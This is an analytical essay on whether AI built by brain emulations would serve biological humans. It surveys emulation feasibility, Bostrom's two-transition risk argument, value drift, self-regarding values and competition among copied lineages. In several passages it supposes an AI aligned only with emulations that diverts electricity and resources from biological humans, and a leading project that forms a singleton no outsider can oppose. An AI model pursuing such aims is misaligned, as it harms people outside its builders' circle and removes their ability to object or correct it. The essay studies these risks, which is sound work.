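# Whose Values Would AI Built by Brain Emulations Serve?

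## Emulations, designed AI and the two transitions

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Technicians would scan the person's brain in enough detail to record how its cells connect and behave, and software would reproduce those workings closely enough to think and act as that person would. The software person is called an emulation, or em. Unlike ems, biological humans live in ordinary bodies and think at ordinary speed.

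Much of the interest in emulation comes from worries about AI. Emulations would start out with human values, so they might be safer than AI that engineers build from scratch, and they might be able to build such AI safely. If emulations build the world's most capable AI and it does exactly what they want, will biological humans get what they want too?

### What an emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means that work, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, its answer would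 most likely be made up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters a good deal for values, because a model of what a person has said gives little assurance about what that person would want in a situation they never wrote about, such as designing a superhuman AI.

Building an emulation takes three capabilities. Researchers have to record neurons in a living brain to learn how the cells respond. They have to map the wiring, or connectome, which today means chemically fixing a dead brain, slicing it into sections tens of nanometres thick, imaging every slice and tracing each cell through the stack. Then they have to write a model that combines the recordings with the map, and test it against brain activity that was not used to build it and against the behaviour of a body. Mapping the wiring with present methods destroys the brain, so the donors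 would not be among the biological humans whose interests are at stake.

Emulating a brain takes more than a wiring diagram. Neuroscientists have had one for the worm *C. elegans* for nearly forty years, but in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* the doctoral student Davy Deng notes that nobody has yet managed to emulate the worm's brain activity from it. Binder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, separates two things that the diagram leaves out. One is how a neuron responds to its inputs over the next few milliseconds or seconds, which he thinks researchers can probably work out. The other is the set of rules by which connections change over hours and days, which he regards as the critical uncertainty. A model without those rules might behave plausibly for some minutes but could not learn anything, and one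 with slightly wrong rules might drift into a different personality. An emulation would therefore need accurate rules to spend years on AI research.

Once a mind is software, its operators can copy it much like any other file. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman expects copies to be cheap to make and to diverge from one another after copying. A lineage consists of all the emulations that descend from one scanned person, directly or through other copies. Shulman also expects evolutionary pressure to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

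Operators can also store a snapshot of an emulation and start new copies from it whenever they like. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman imagine people saving themselves at a moment of peak productivity and rebooting once they begin to feel different. They add, half joking, that Big Brother could use the same method to keep someone's goals from changing.

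Finally, software can move to faster hardware. An emulation's speed-up is how many times faster it runs than a biological brain, and its subjective time is clock time multiplied by the speed-up. At a speed-up of five, an emulation lives through five subjective years in one calendar year.

### Designed AI, and aligned with whom

Designed AI is AI that people build by engineering or training, without copying a particular brain. Today's large language models are designed AI, even though they learn from human writing. Max Schons, who led work on the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute in Seattle that such models are in a sense brain simulators, because they reproduce some human behaviour without the architecture that produces it in us.

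Alignment means making an AI pursue what some chosen person or group wants or values. People often speak of "aligned AI" without saying whom it is aligned with. An AI aligned with a firm's owners may serve the firm's customers badly, and better engineering will not settle whether it should serve the owners or the customers.

Proposals meant to serve everyone involve the same choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" would have an AI work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more and had thought longer, and then act where those wishes agree. Someone still has to choose the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wishes the AI is to work out and carry out. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions digital minds among those whose inclusion has to be decided. If digital minds write the specification, they may be the ones deciding whether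 to include biological humans.

### Two transitions

Emulations would probably not be the last step. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether anyone should promote emulation research as a safer route to machine intelligence. His main complication is that a world that reaches emulation first still faces a second transition, the arrival of advanced designed AI, because emulation would not make designed AI obsolete. Mature designed AI would be the more powerful technology and would make emulation obsolete for every purpose except preserving individual minds. Salamon and Shulman also conclude that a second transition would follow. They argue that if human scientists can design general AI, emulated scientists can design it faster, so a world of emulations is "not a stable state" unless AI research somehow stops for good.

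The emulation-first path involves two transitions, and either could end in existential catastrophe. If *p* is the probability that the emulation transition does, and *q* is the probability that the later AI transition does, given that the world survived the first, then the total risk is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. The alternative is to meet designed AI without emulations, at risk *r*. To illustrate with invented numbers, if *r* were 20% and *p* were 10%, emulations would have to cut the risk from designed AI nearly in half, to a *q* of about 11%, just to make the two paths equally risky.

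Bostrom thinks emulations would reduce the risk from designed AI. Fast and numerous emulations would narrow the gap in ability between the new AI and whoever tries to control it, though he gives this limited weight because the gap could still be wide. Emulations of unusually able people would help further. The leading project could also fit much more research into its lead over rivals. On balance he expects *q* to be lower than *r*, but he finds it very unclear whether the total risk is lower. He thinks the emulation-first path looks attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about biological humanity's chances of managing AI on its own.

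He also has doubts about the earlier transition. Capturing a person's motives might take a very faithful emulation, and a faithful copy of a human being can still be selfish or cruel. A push towards emulation might also produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without copying anyone's values. He sees no clear reason to expect emulations to bring slower change than AI would. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, suggests there may be particular reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation.

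The sum leaves open whose catastrophes count. For example, it doesn't settle whether the second transition has gone well if emulations build an AI that looks after emulations very well but neglects everyone else.

### How the emulations' AI could fail biological humans

The AI might not do what its builders want. This would be a control failure, the same alignment problem that human developers face, and the emulations would be among its victims.

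Or the AI might do what its builders want after their values have changed. Value drift is change over time in what a person, a lineage or a society ultimately cares about. Suppose a lineage of emulations descends from a doctor who cared above all about ending disease. After centuries of subjective time among other emulations, who do not catch diseases, its members might care mainly about something else, and an AI that served them faithfully would pursue that instead.

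The AI's actions could conflict with what biological humans want even if it does what its builders want and their values have not changed. Many human values are self-regarding, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. Take an engineer who wants poor countries to grow rich and also wants to live a long and comfortable life herself. Her emulation has the same wish about poor countries, but its wish for a long and comfortable life is now about itself, because "I" refers to the emulation. An AI aligned with a million such copies would have reason to use chips and electricity to keep them comfortable, and biological humans might have wanted those resources for something else.

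Drift and self-regard call for different remedies. Freezing the engineer's values on the day of her scan would prevent drift, which takes time to develop, but it would leave her self-regard intact, and the copy would direct that self-regard at itself from its first moment. Greater skill at alignment, the emulations' main advantage in Bostrom's comparison, guards only against control failure. If the builders' values have drifted, or if they mainly want good things for themselves, greater skill helps them get more of what they want. The dispute over emulation-built AI is therefore mostly about drift and self-regard.

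### Where emulation stands in 2026

All of this is a long way from current neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at single-neuron resolution. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Human checkers had fully corrected the maps of 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Raw images of an entire human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

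Work on the fruit fly is advancing. In March 2026, Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the company Eon Systems had done this with "91% behavior accuracy". The company's own technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is much more careful. The team joined an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to an existing virtual body, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom away imaginary dust, and eats. But visual input barely affects its behavior, the brain model steers through only a handful of output neurons, and separately trained controllers move the legs in imitation of a walking fly.

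Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing from the model. Those are about the nearest things a fly has to motives, so the demonstration says next to nothing about whether emulation preserves what an animal wants. It also falls short of the "minimal brain emulation" that Zanichelli and colleagues define, which requires connections that grow and change and more detailed neurons than Eon's model uses. (Philip Shiu, whose brain model Eon started from, belongs to both teams.)

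Brain maps keep improving. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which at more than 166,000 neurons is the largest brain map so far. They also say that modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons remains out of reach. According to the McGovern Institute's article, researchers estimate that a mouse map will take another 10 to 15 years. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in perhaps three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. Schons, whom Binder quotes, guesses that the first human model will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, provided that an emulation of a small brain succeeds first. He allows that the human model could come 20 to 50 years later than that.

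Advanced AI would bring those dates forward, but emulation would still take time. Binder thinks that if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take six months on a very optimistic estimate and more than a year on a realistic one. Laboratory neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, a mouse has to be emulated before a person, and the scan itself takes months.

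The first emulations would also be expensive. Binder estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end, H100-class AI chips, mostly because its connections must stay in memory all the time. At his central figure of 20,000 chips, an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, and the world's stock of such computing power at the end of 2026 could run around 2,000 of them.

They would not be very fast either. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip must finish a step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step has 20 microseconds, and the neuron calculations take about 11 of them. At ten times human speed, each step has only 10 microseconds, which is too few, so Binder puts the limit at about five times human speed. By contrast, Salamon and Shulman discuss speed-ups of a hundred or a thousand times, and one of Bostrom's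 illustrations uses 100,000.

Binder's limit applies to early emulations that run on present-day hardware and model each neuron in detail. A compressed emulation might be far cheaper to run, though he doubts that compression would preserve how a person thinks and changes over years. He also says that the appendices, which contain much of the detailed accounting, are less polished and were mostly produced by an AI model, so the figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude. Even so, they suggest that an early population of emulations would be small, expensive and only modestly fast. The large, fast populations described in older literature would need much better hardware or successful compression.

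Designed AI is far ahead of emulation, and Binder thinks emulation will almost certainly come after at least weak forms of general AI. The question of whose values an emulation-built AI would serve is therefore conditional. It could arise if governments halted designed AI for long enough that emulations caught up. In a calculation he calls deliberately very stylised, Binder gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if they were, a 10% chance that geopolitics would permit such a halt. Salamon and Shulman mention another route in passing, in which a limited, partly controlled AI helps to create the emulations, and they then build the more powerful AI.

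## The view that emulations would pass human values on to their AI

The hopeful view is that emulations would bring human motives to the building of AI, along with far more time than biological researchers could have. Emulations that think a thousand times faster than anyone alive today would still be people, and they would build the kind of AI that careful people would build if nobody were rushing them.

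### Emulations as a platform

Salamon and Shulman start from the worry that a designed mind could want almost anything. Values differ starkly across the animal kingdom, and the range of possible values is much wider. Most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale would kill us, so for us to survive, an engineer who builds a powerful mind from scratch must give it values from a very small part of that range. A copied person starts near that part, because she already cares whether people live. Salamon, who gave the talk, qualifies this with a "maybe" and shows a picture of marching soldiers.

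Since we already know roughly how humans behave, governments could write rules and build safeguards for emulations before the first one exists, which is much harder to do for an AI of unknown design. That would help in an arms race, where each side is tempted to drop safety work to move faster. Salamon also expects emulations to be more cautious than we are, because they might live indefinitely and would already have been through one radical technological change. Operators could also test and restart the same emulated person many times, though she acknowledges that moral objections might prevent it.

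Another advantage is that emulations would speed up as computer hardware improved, which humans don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky jokes about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. To emulations, computers would not seem to get any faster, and they would find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were testing.

Most of this is evidence that emulations would be careful, but not that they would be careful on our behalf. An emulation who expects to live for ten thousand years has an excellent reason to prevent a disaster that would kill her. She has less reason to worry about one that would harm only biological humans, unless she also cares about them.

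### How much time a lead buys

The subjective time available for safety work is the project's lead over its rivals multiplied by the emulations' speed-up. Salamon and Shulman base their example on the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. If a project with that lead ran its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. Bostrom imagines a lead of six months and a speed-up of 100,000, which gives 50,000 years. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, Binder estimates that early emulations would run at no more than five times human speed, which would turn a six-month lead into two and a half years.

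| Lead | Speed-up | Subjective time | Clock time to compute 0.1 ms of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1,000 | 4,000 years | 0.1 microseconds |
| 6 months | 100,000 | 50,000 years | 1 nanosecond |
| 4 years | 5 | 20 years | 20 microseconds |
| 6 months | 5 | 2.5 years | 20 microseconds |

The last column gives the time the chips in Binder's model would have for each synchronized step. At a speed-up of 100, a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to cross the network and return, leaving no time for calculation. At Bostrom's speed-up, a step would last a nanosecond. Light travels about 30 centimetres in that time, so a machine that kept all its parts synchronized at that rate would need to be about the size of a shoebox. The larger speed-ups would therefore require a very different machine or an enormously compressed emulation. Even a speed-up of five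 is well beyond current practice. Binder mentions a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons that ran on 14,000 graphics chips at about 1/120 of real time.

Copying could make up for some of the missing speed. Bostrom suggests that, given enough hardware, the project could set many copies to work on separate parts of the problem. On Binder's estimates, one per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 would run about 20 emulations. In six months at five times human speed, they would live through a combined 50 years, as much as a hundred biological researchers would in that time. At his price of $40,000 an hour for each emulation, the computing would cost about $3.5 billion, far more than hiring the hundred researchers.

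The need for experiments would also limit emulations' progress, because the slow computers that Salamon counts as an advantage would make them wait for results. If training a test model takes a month, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 83 subjective years for the result. In a four-year lead, they could run 48 such experiments one after another, as many as biological researchers could. They would have to spend most of their 4,000 subjective years on theory. The extra time would be a huge benefit if alignment is mainly a matter of thinking hard, but a much smaller one if researchers have to train large models and see what they do.

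The multiplication also leaves out what the emulations would do with their time. Bostrom's example assumes that the first ones are cooperative, patient and focused on safety. He adds that the leading project could use its six months to form a singleton, a single power that no rival can challenge, and then give its researchers as much time as they liked. That would be best for the safety work, but by then biological humans outside the project would have no way to object to the results.

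### Emulations as overseers

A more modest argument is that if emulations were cheap, developers could afford to have a human mind check far more of what their AI does. Keeping a person "in the loop", meaning that someone checks the AI's work before it takes effect, is one way to make AI safer, but biological people are slow and expensive checkers.

Some advocates also expect emulations to reduce the demand for designed AI. Much of AI's commercial appeal is that it can work fast and be copied. Emulations would offer the same advantages, so investors might put less money into AI and it might arrive later. People in a world with emulations would also have learned to police computers. Emulated criminals and spies could think very quickly and copy themselves onto other people's machines, and honest emulations would fear being held captive on a private server. Both dangers would give people reason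 to inspect any computer large enough to run a mind, and the same inspectors could look for dangerous AI.

The first of these arguments fails at Binder's prices. An hour of an emulation's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, against about $200 for a senior professional, so adding emulations would make oversight 40 to 200 times as expensive. Prices could fall a long way, though. The argument about demand is also shaky because, as its supporters acknowledge, an economy full of emulations might grow so fast that even a small share of its investment would pay for more AI research than we have now.

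The policing argument seems the strongest of the three, and it hardly depends on emulations inheriting human kindness. Emulations would want inspections because they feared for their own safety. Biological humans would also benefit, but only while both groups feared the same machines.

### Alignment as a kind of copying

A bolder version of the view holds that emulation is the only method of alignment we already know to be possible. Scanning a woman's brain and running the copy at high speed would produce an agent more capable than she is that wants much the same things. Its defenders claim that a typical emulation would care about its original at least a little. If it ruled the world, they say, it would keep her safe and comfortable, and it would certainly not take her apart for raw materials. They think the match in values could be nearly perfect for some people, such as the very sentimental,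 though not for everyone.

They also suspect that nothing else would work. To serve this woman well in situations she had never faced, an AI would have to predict what she would want in each of them. That might require a model of her so detailed that it amounted to an emulation, so on this view aligning an AI with someone is a roundabout way of uploading her.

The defenders admit some exceptions. An emulation might turn on its original if she forced it to work constantly for no reward. One that ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane, and even a contented one would tend to drift away from its original over time.

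The larger problem is that this kind of alignment links each copy to only one person. At least one of its advocates says he doesn't believe in "human values" in general, only in aligning a particular AI with a particular human. People who were scanned would then have a powerful ally, but other people might not.

In an online exchange in 2025, a critic asked this advocate why the first uploads, once they had gained power, would decide to upload anybody else. He replied that he couldn't guarantee his own place among them, though he would fight for it. If he got in, he would probably next upload many of his fellow members of the rationalist community, an online group the critic also belonged to, and he would probably not make himself sole ruler. Another commenter had worried about cruel or fanatical uploads. He proposed uploading more than ten people early on, and eventually perhaps everyone,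 so that the decent ones could band together and enforce norms as people do now.

The answer is honest, but it describes only one man's good intentions. His second batch would be people much like the first. The norms would protect uploads from one another, because uploads would have the power to enforce them. But anyone still waiting for a scan, or who never wanted one, would depend on the uploads' goodwill.

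### Bostrom's doubts about inherited motives

Bostrom grants that an emulation is more likely to have human-like motives than an AI that might care only about paperclips. He isn't sure how much this improves safety, and he doesn't assume that emulations would inherit human motives.

He worries that copying someone's motives might take a more faithful emulation than copying their ability to do a job, as *Superintelligence 27* notes. Binder collects some medical evidence that also suggests this. Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so basic ability seems to survive serious damage. Personality seems more fragile. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. Binder thinks it quite possible that an upload would in effect be drunk or insane.

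Operators would presumably notice if an emulation acted drunk. A more worrying emulation would do excellent research and remember its childhood but have lost a little of the original person's sympathy for other people. Competence tests wouldn't detect the loss, and the emulation might not notice it either.

Even if the copy is perfect, the original person may have been selfish or cruel. Bostrom thinks it may be hard to predict how even someone of exceptional virtue would act in radically alien circumstances, with superhuman intelligence and a chance to dominate the world. This weakens the claim that emulations are a known quantity. We know a lot about how people behave among billions of rough equals who can usually stop them if they go too far. We have some discouraging historical evidence about people with great power, but none about people who also have thousands of copies of themselves.

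Enhancement would make prediction even harder. As Bostrom says, knowing what an unmodified emulation can do is different from knowing how it will respond to changes meant to make it smarter. Salamon concedes that emulated brains "can become inhuman fast" once researchers begin to edit them.

The usual reply is that emulations don't have to be angels. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer, calls inherited values a double-edged sword, because they may include aggression and a taste for power. But it argues that emulations need only be safer than the other routes to general AI. (It also cites a workshop that rated emulation potentially the most impactful of the neuroscience-based approaches and the least technically feasible.)

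This seems right, but it makes the case for emulation depend on how bad the alternative is. When Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, it was natural to imagine that designed AI would have nothing in common with us. Binder doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than today's kind of AI. He argues that engineers can see much more of what goes on inside a language model, and that by the time emulations exist, they will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI. Language models have also learned a great deal about human values from human writing. But the advocates of emulation still have a point, because a model could know what people value without caring about it, while a faithful copy of a kind person would care.

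### What a perfect copy of a selfish man wants

An emulation of a selfish person would care about itself, though, and not about the original. Suppose a scanner can copy a man called Victor without harming him, and Victor's only aims are to be rich, safe and admired. His emulation wakes up with the same aims but, like the copied engineer's wish for a comfortable life, they now refer to the emulation. If it builds a perfectly aligned AI, the AI will spend the world's electricity on the emulation's servers and leave Victor's house without power. This doesn't depend on a scanning error, since a better scanner would only copy Victor's selfishness more exactly.

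Most people are less selfish than Victor, and for them a simple model shows how much would carry over. Suppose someone cares about two things: an impartial goal, such as ending malaria, and her own comfort. Give the goal a weight of *a* and her comfort a weight of 1 − *a*. Suppose also that each extra unit of resources does less good than the last, so that the value of spending *x* on the goal and *y* on herself is

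*a* ln *x* + (1 − *a*) ln *y*.

If she has 100 units to spend, her best choice is to put 100*a* into the goal and keep the rest. With *a* at 0.2, an AI that served her would spend 20 units on malaria and 80 on her. An AI that served her copy would also spend 20 on malaria, but it would spend the other 80 on the copy. The original would get nothing for herself, even though her copy has all her values.

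Love for particular people is an intermediate case. If the woman has a daughter, the copy remembers the girl and presumably loves her as much as the woman does, so the daughter now has an exceptionally powerful protector. The copy might also feel some affection for its original, as advocates of uploading expect. But most biological humans would be neither the original nor anyone the copy loves, so they would have to rely on its impartial concern for others.

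Victor would do better with an ordinary AI that engineers had managed to align with him. If he told it that he wanted to be rich, it would try to make Victor rich rather than itself.

### Choosing whom to copy

Defenders of emulation can reply that developers could scan someone other than Victor. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Eth argued in 2017 that emulation is probably the best path to safe general AI, especially if the people emulated are particularly moral. In the model above, the gap between copy and original shrinks as *a* approaches one. Emulations of people who really care about everyone would spend nearly everything on aims that biological humans could share. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), which considers whom to upload first, argues for uploading a team of AI safety researchers simultaneously in case one emulation behaves badly.

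This is the best answer to the problem of selfishness, and it would surely rule out the worst outcomes. It is less clear that it would bring *a* close to one. Selectors would have to judge candidates by how they behaved as ordinary people with ordinary powers, who may never have had to choose between their principles and a thousand years of life. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* also reports the objection that an emulation may be less moral than its original because its surroundings and abilities are so different.

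The candidates would also be unrepresentative of the public. As long as scanning destroys the brain, the only volunteers will be people willing to give up their bodies and live as software. People who treasure bodily life, or whose religion forbids uploading, will not apply. The critic in the 2025 exchange raised the similar problem that selecting for skill in philosophy would produce a much higher proportion of atheists than in the public, and many people would object that the candidates' views were not theirs. Impartial people can disagree about what is good for everyone, and this group might sincerely conclude that everyone would be better off uploaded.

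A team is a good defence against one bad member but a weaker one against a bias that all its members share. After the upload, the researchers would all have an interest in how the world treats emulations. For example, twenty conscientious researchers could restrain a colleague who tried to seize power and still agree that the next power station should supply their servers.

The selectors could also ask candidates to promise, before the scan, to build an AI that serves biological humans. *Uploading Brain into Computer* raises the question of whether an emulation would be legally responsible for a contract that only its original signed. The emulation would at least remember signing, and if the selectors had chosen well, it might feel bound by the promise. But its original would have made the promise when she was a biological human herself and so among the people the promise protected.

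## The view that emulations' values would leave human values behind

An emulation would keep such a promise only as long as it cared about doing so, and its values could change a great deal before the AI was ready. On the pessimistic view, the emulations who finally built the AI might want almost nothing that biological humans would recognise as worth wanting, even if the first emulation had been a perfect copy of a decent person.

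Pessimists can point to five possible causes of a departure from human values. Odd people might upload first. Their emulations might learn by slightly wrong rules. They might spend centuries of subjective time in a society very unlike ours. Operators might alter their minds to make them more useful. Lineages might also compete to grow, which could change the population's values without changing any individual's. If a lineage of misers grows faster than every other lineage, most emulations will eventually be misers.

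### The first people to upload

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about an economy of emulations, told Horgan that most emulations would descend from the few hundred people who were most productive in that world. He thinks they would still have mostly the same range of desires as we do, because their desires would come from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans.

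By contrast, a 2016 Econlib critique of Hanson's book suggests that if only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans uploads, it would consist of the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve their employers without complaint. The two claims are compatible, because a few hundred workaholics might have every human desire between them, but in very unusual proportions, which copying would then spread to most of the population.

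Employers might also look for particular beliefs about personal identity. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable views, because an employer could get more work out of copies that didn't mind deletion. Such views are not rare. In a survey of philosophers that he cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

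Since early scans might fail, the volunteers would also tend to be people who take big risks, which is a worrying trait in someone about to design a superhuman AI. People who are keen on uploading today are often worried about AI too, which might offset this. Starting with the frozen brains of people who had already died might also help, because nobody would have to risk their life on the scan.

None of this takes emulations' values outside the human range, since some people are already reckless workaholics. But any later changes would start from values that are unusual among humans.

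### Errors in how an emulation learns

Neuroscientists have trouble working out the rules by which a brain's connections change as it learns. The methods that can resolve single connections throughout a brain destroy the tissue, so nobody can image the same brain in that detail twice. Researchers can watch neurons change in a dish, but conditions there may not resemble those in a working brain.

Faulty rules could alter an emulation's personality, as some drugs alter a person's. They could also push the emulation into states that no biological brain can reach, and we have no experience of those states.

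Small errors could add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty rule reduces an emulation's concern for other people by a thousandth each week. Nobody would notice in the first month. After ten subjective years, the emulation would have about 59% of the concern it started with, and after fifty years about 7%. A test covering those fifty years would take ten calendar years if the emulation ran at five times human speed.

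Making more copies wouldn't average the error out, because they would all run on the same software. A faulty rule could shift every copy in the same direction, whereas ordinary life changes different people in different ways. But an error that damaged sympathy might well also damage something easier to measure, such as memory, which would give the developers a chance to find it.

### Centuries in an unfamiliar society

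Even with perfect rules, people change as they live. The best evidence on how much comes from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people about their values over many years. There are very few long ones. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier publications as taking a true lifespan approach to adults.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The surveys measured nine kinds of value, such as security, benevolence and power. For each value, the researchers calculated how well people's rank relative to one another in one survey predicted their rank in another. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place, and 0 would mean that the first ranking did not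 predict the second. The average correlation was 0.53 from one survey to the next, a gap of one to three years, and 0.44 over the whole twelve years.

Much of the apparent change behind the 0.53 correlation between surveys a couple of years apart is probably noise, because people answer short questionnaires a bit differently on different days. (The survey measured power with a single item.) If values really moved that much between surveys and never moved back, the correlation over all six gaps would have dropped to about 0.02. Dividing the twelve-year figure by the short-gap figure removes most of this noise and leaves a correlation of about 0.83 over roughly a decade.

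That is fairly reassuring about a decade but almost no help with a millennium, because twelve years of data are too little to show whether the correlation would keep falling or level off. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 0.15 after a century and practically zero after a thousand years. If people's values instead vary around a fixed core, it might stay near 0.8 forever.

People also varied widely around these averages. Leijen and colleagues compared how each person ranked the nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of the people it was below 0.47, and at least one person almost completely reversed the order. If a single lineage ran the AI project, the outcome would depend heavily on how stable its founder's values were.

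Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* that values keep developing throughout adulthood, but more slowly than in youth. They used two German panels. One followed 242 people, all with ties to the peace movement, from 1999 to 2017. The other drew on 7,833 people from a national survey that ran from 1990 to 2016, though most took part for only some of that time.

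In the national survey, the correlations between people's values in 1995 and 2004 ranged from 0.50 for partnership and children down to 0.32 for social engagement and helping others. People's rankings relative to one another were therefore least stable for the kind of concern that biological humans would most need emulations to keep. But the average importance of helping others rose with age, a change that biological humans would welcome.

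The longest study concerns personality, which overlaps with values but isn't the same thing. Around 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 children, aged about 14, on six characteristics such as self-confidence and conscientiousness. For *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) followed up 174 of them at age 77, who rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. Simple correlations showed no significant stability in any of the six characteristics, but a more elaborate model that allowed for differences between raters showed some stability in steadiness of mood.

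Earlier researchers had found more stability over shorter intervals. Harris and colleagues cite correlations of 0.28 to 0.74 for men who took the same test 30 years apart, and of 0.19 to 0.38 on three traits for Harvard graduates after about 45 years. The comparison is imperfect because the Scots were still children when the study began and their teachers did the first ratings. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a figure for ten years holds for sixty.

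Moving to a new society may change values more than the passing of time does. Rudnev (2014) found in *Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants* that European migrants' values matched those of the country where they lived more closely than those of the country of their birth. His data came from a single point in time, so some migrants may have picked countries that already suited them. *The New State That We Are Building*, a study of authoritarian attitudes, mentions two projects that followed migrants over time. Both found that values changed after the move, but in one project the values had returned to their old levels at a follow-up two years later. Emulations would make a much bigger move, and it is hard to say whether their values would also return to their old levels.

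The reasons people's values change, or don't, might not apply to emulations either. Smallenbroek and colleagues link the changes they found to events such as starting a career and having children. An emulation might never have a child or grow old. It would also lose some things that may keep our values stable, such as a body that gets hungry and ill, and neighbours who live much as we do. Conversation with biological humans would be difficult too, because an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait nearly three hours for someone to finish a ten-second sentence. Emulations would mostly talk to each other, and if their values all shifted together, none of them would seem unusual to the others.

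Emulations might have stable values, partly because they would lack one of the main ways in which human societies change. Leijen and colleagues found that differences in adults' values came mainly from generational differences, and less from changes within a person's life. Emulations wouldn't need to raise children, because each new copy would start with an adult's values.

How much emulations' values would change also depends heavily on their speed. The longest of these value panels lasted 26 years, which would pass in nine and a half days at 1,000 times human speed. But at five times human speed, the likely limit for early emulations, a four-year project would last only 20 subjective years. The panels cover periods of about that length, and they suggest that ordinary experience would change most builders' values only modestly.

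### Competition among lineages

Competition could change a population's values much faster than experience changes one person's. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that fast and cheap copying might once again make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values. Most uploads would value life even when it was hard or short, presumably because those who did not would make fewer copies of themselves.

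Shulman explains why emulations might struggle to earn a living. Suppose an emulation can earn $50 an hour and the computer it runs on costs $10 an hour to rent. Somebody will make another copy and keep the difference. As the copies multiply, they compete for jobs and computers, so wages fall and rents rise until an emulation earns just enough to pay for its hardware. If a rival lineage is 5% more productive, it can offer 5% more rent, and emulations that live on their wages can no longer afford to keep running. An emulation that spends an hour a day playing the violin instead of working would also struggle to pay its rent.

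In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks what such competition would remove, and points out that humans don't live as evolution would now favour. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, but hardly any man does. Economies have been able to grow faster than populations, and incomes to rise, because we don't want that many children and can't produce them quickly. Uploads could double their numbers in days, so a welfare system that guaranteed an income to every new copy would soon go bankrupt.

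Bostrom describes two bad outcomes. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads gradually buy their mental abilities from specialists. An upload might rent an arithmetic module, then a language module, and finally an executive module to manage its life. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose out to those that outsource it. The result could be a rich and clever civilisation with nobody conscious in it. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious but do only repetitive work, and humour, love, games and art die out because they don't pay. Bostrom returned to the theme in *Superintelligence*. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 18* summarises it, artificial minds may lack consciousness if being conscious isn't the most effective way to earn a wage.

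Bostrom is sceptical that music and play could survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Auditors could also inspect an upload's abilities directly, much as lenders today look at bank statements rather than Rolexes. Some costly displays, such as gang violence, are not worth preserving anyway.

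Checking each copy against its original would catch copying errors, but it wouldn't prevent these outcomes, because uploads would also develop new characters as they learned, enhanced themselves and combined modules. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to make many copies of themselves, so the population would contain the winning type from the start. Bostrom raises these possibilities to undermine the confidence that evolution, left to itself, leads to good outcomes. He doesn't predict that they will happen.

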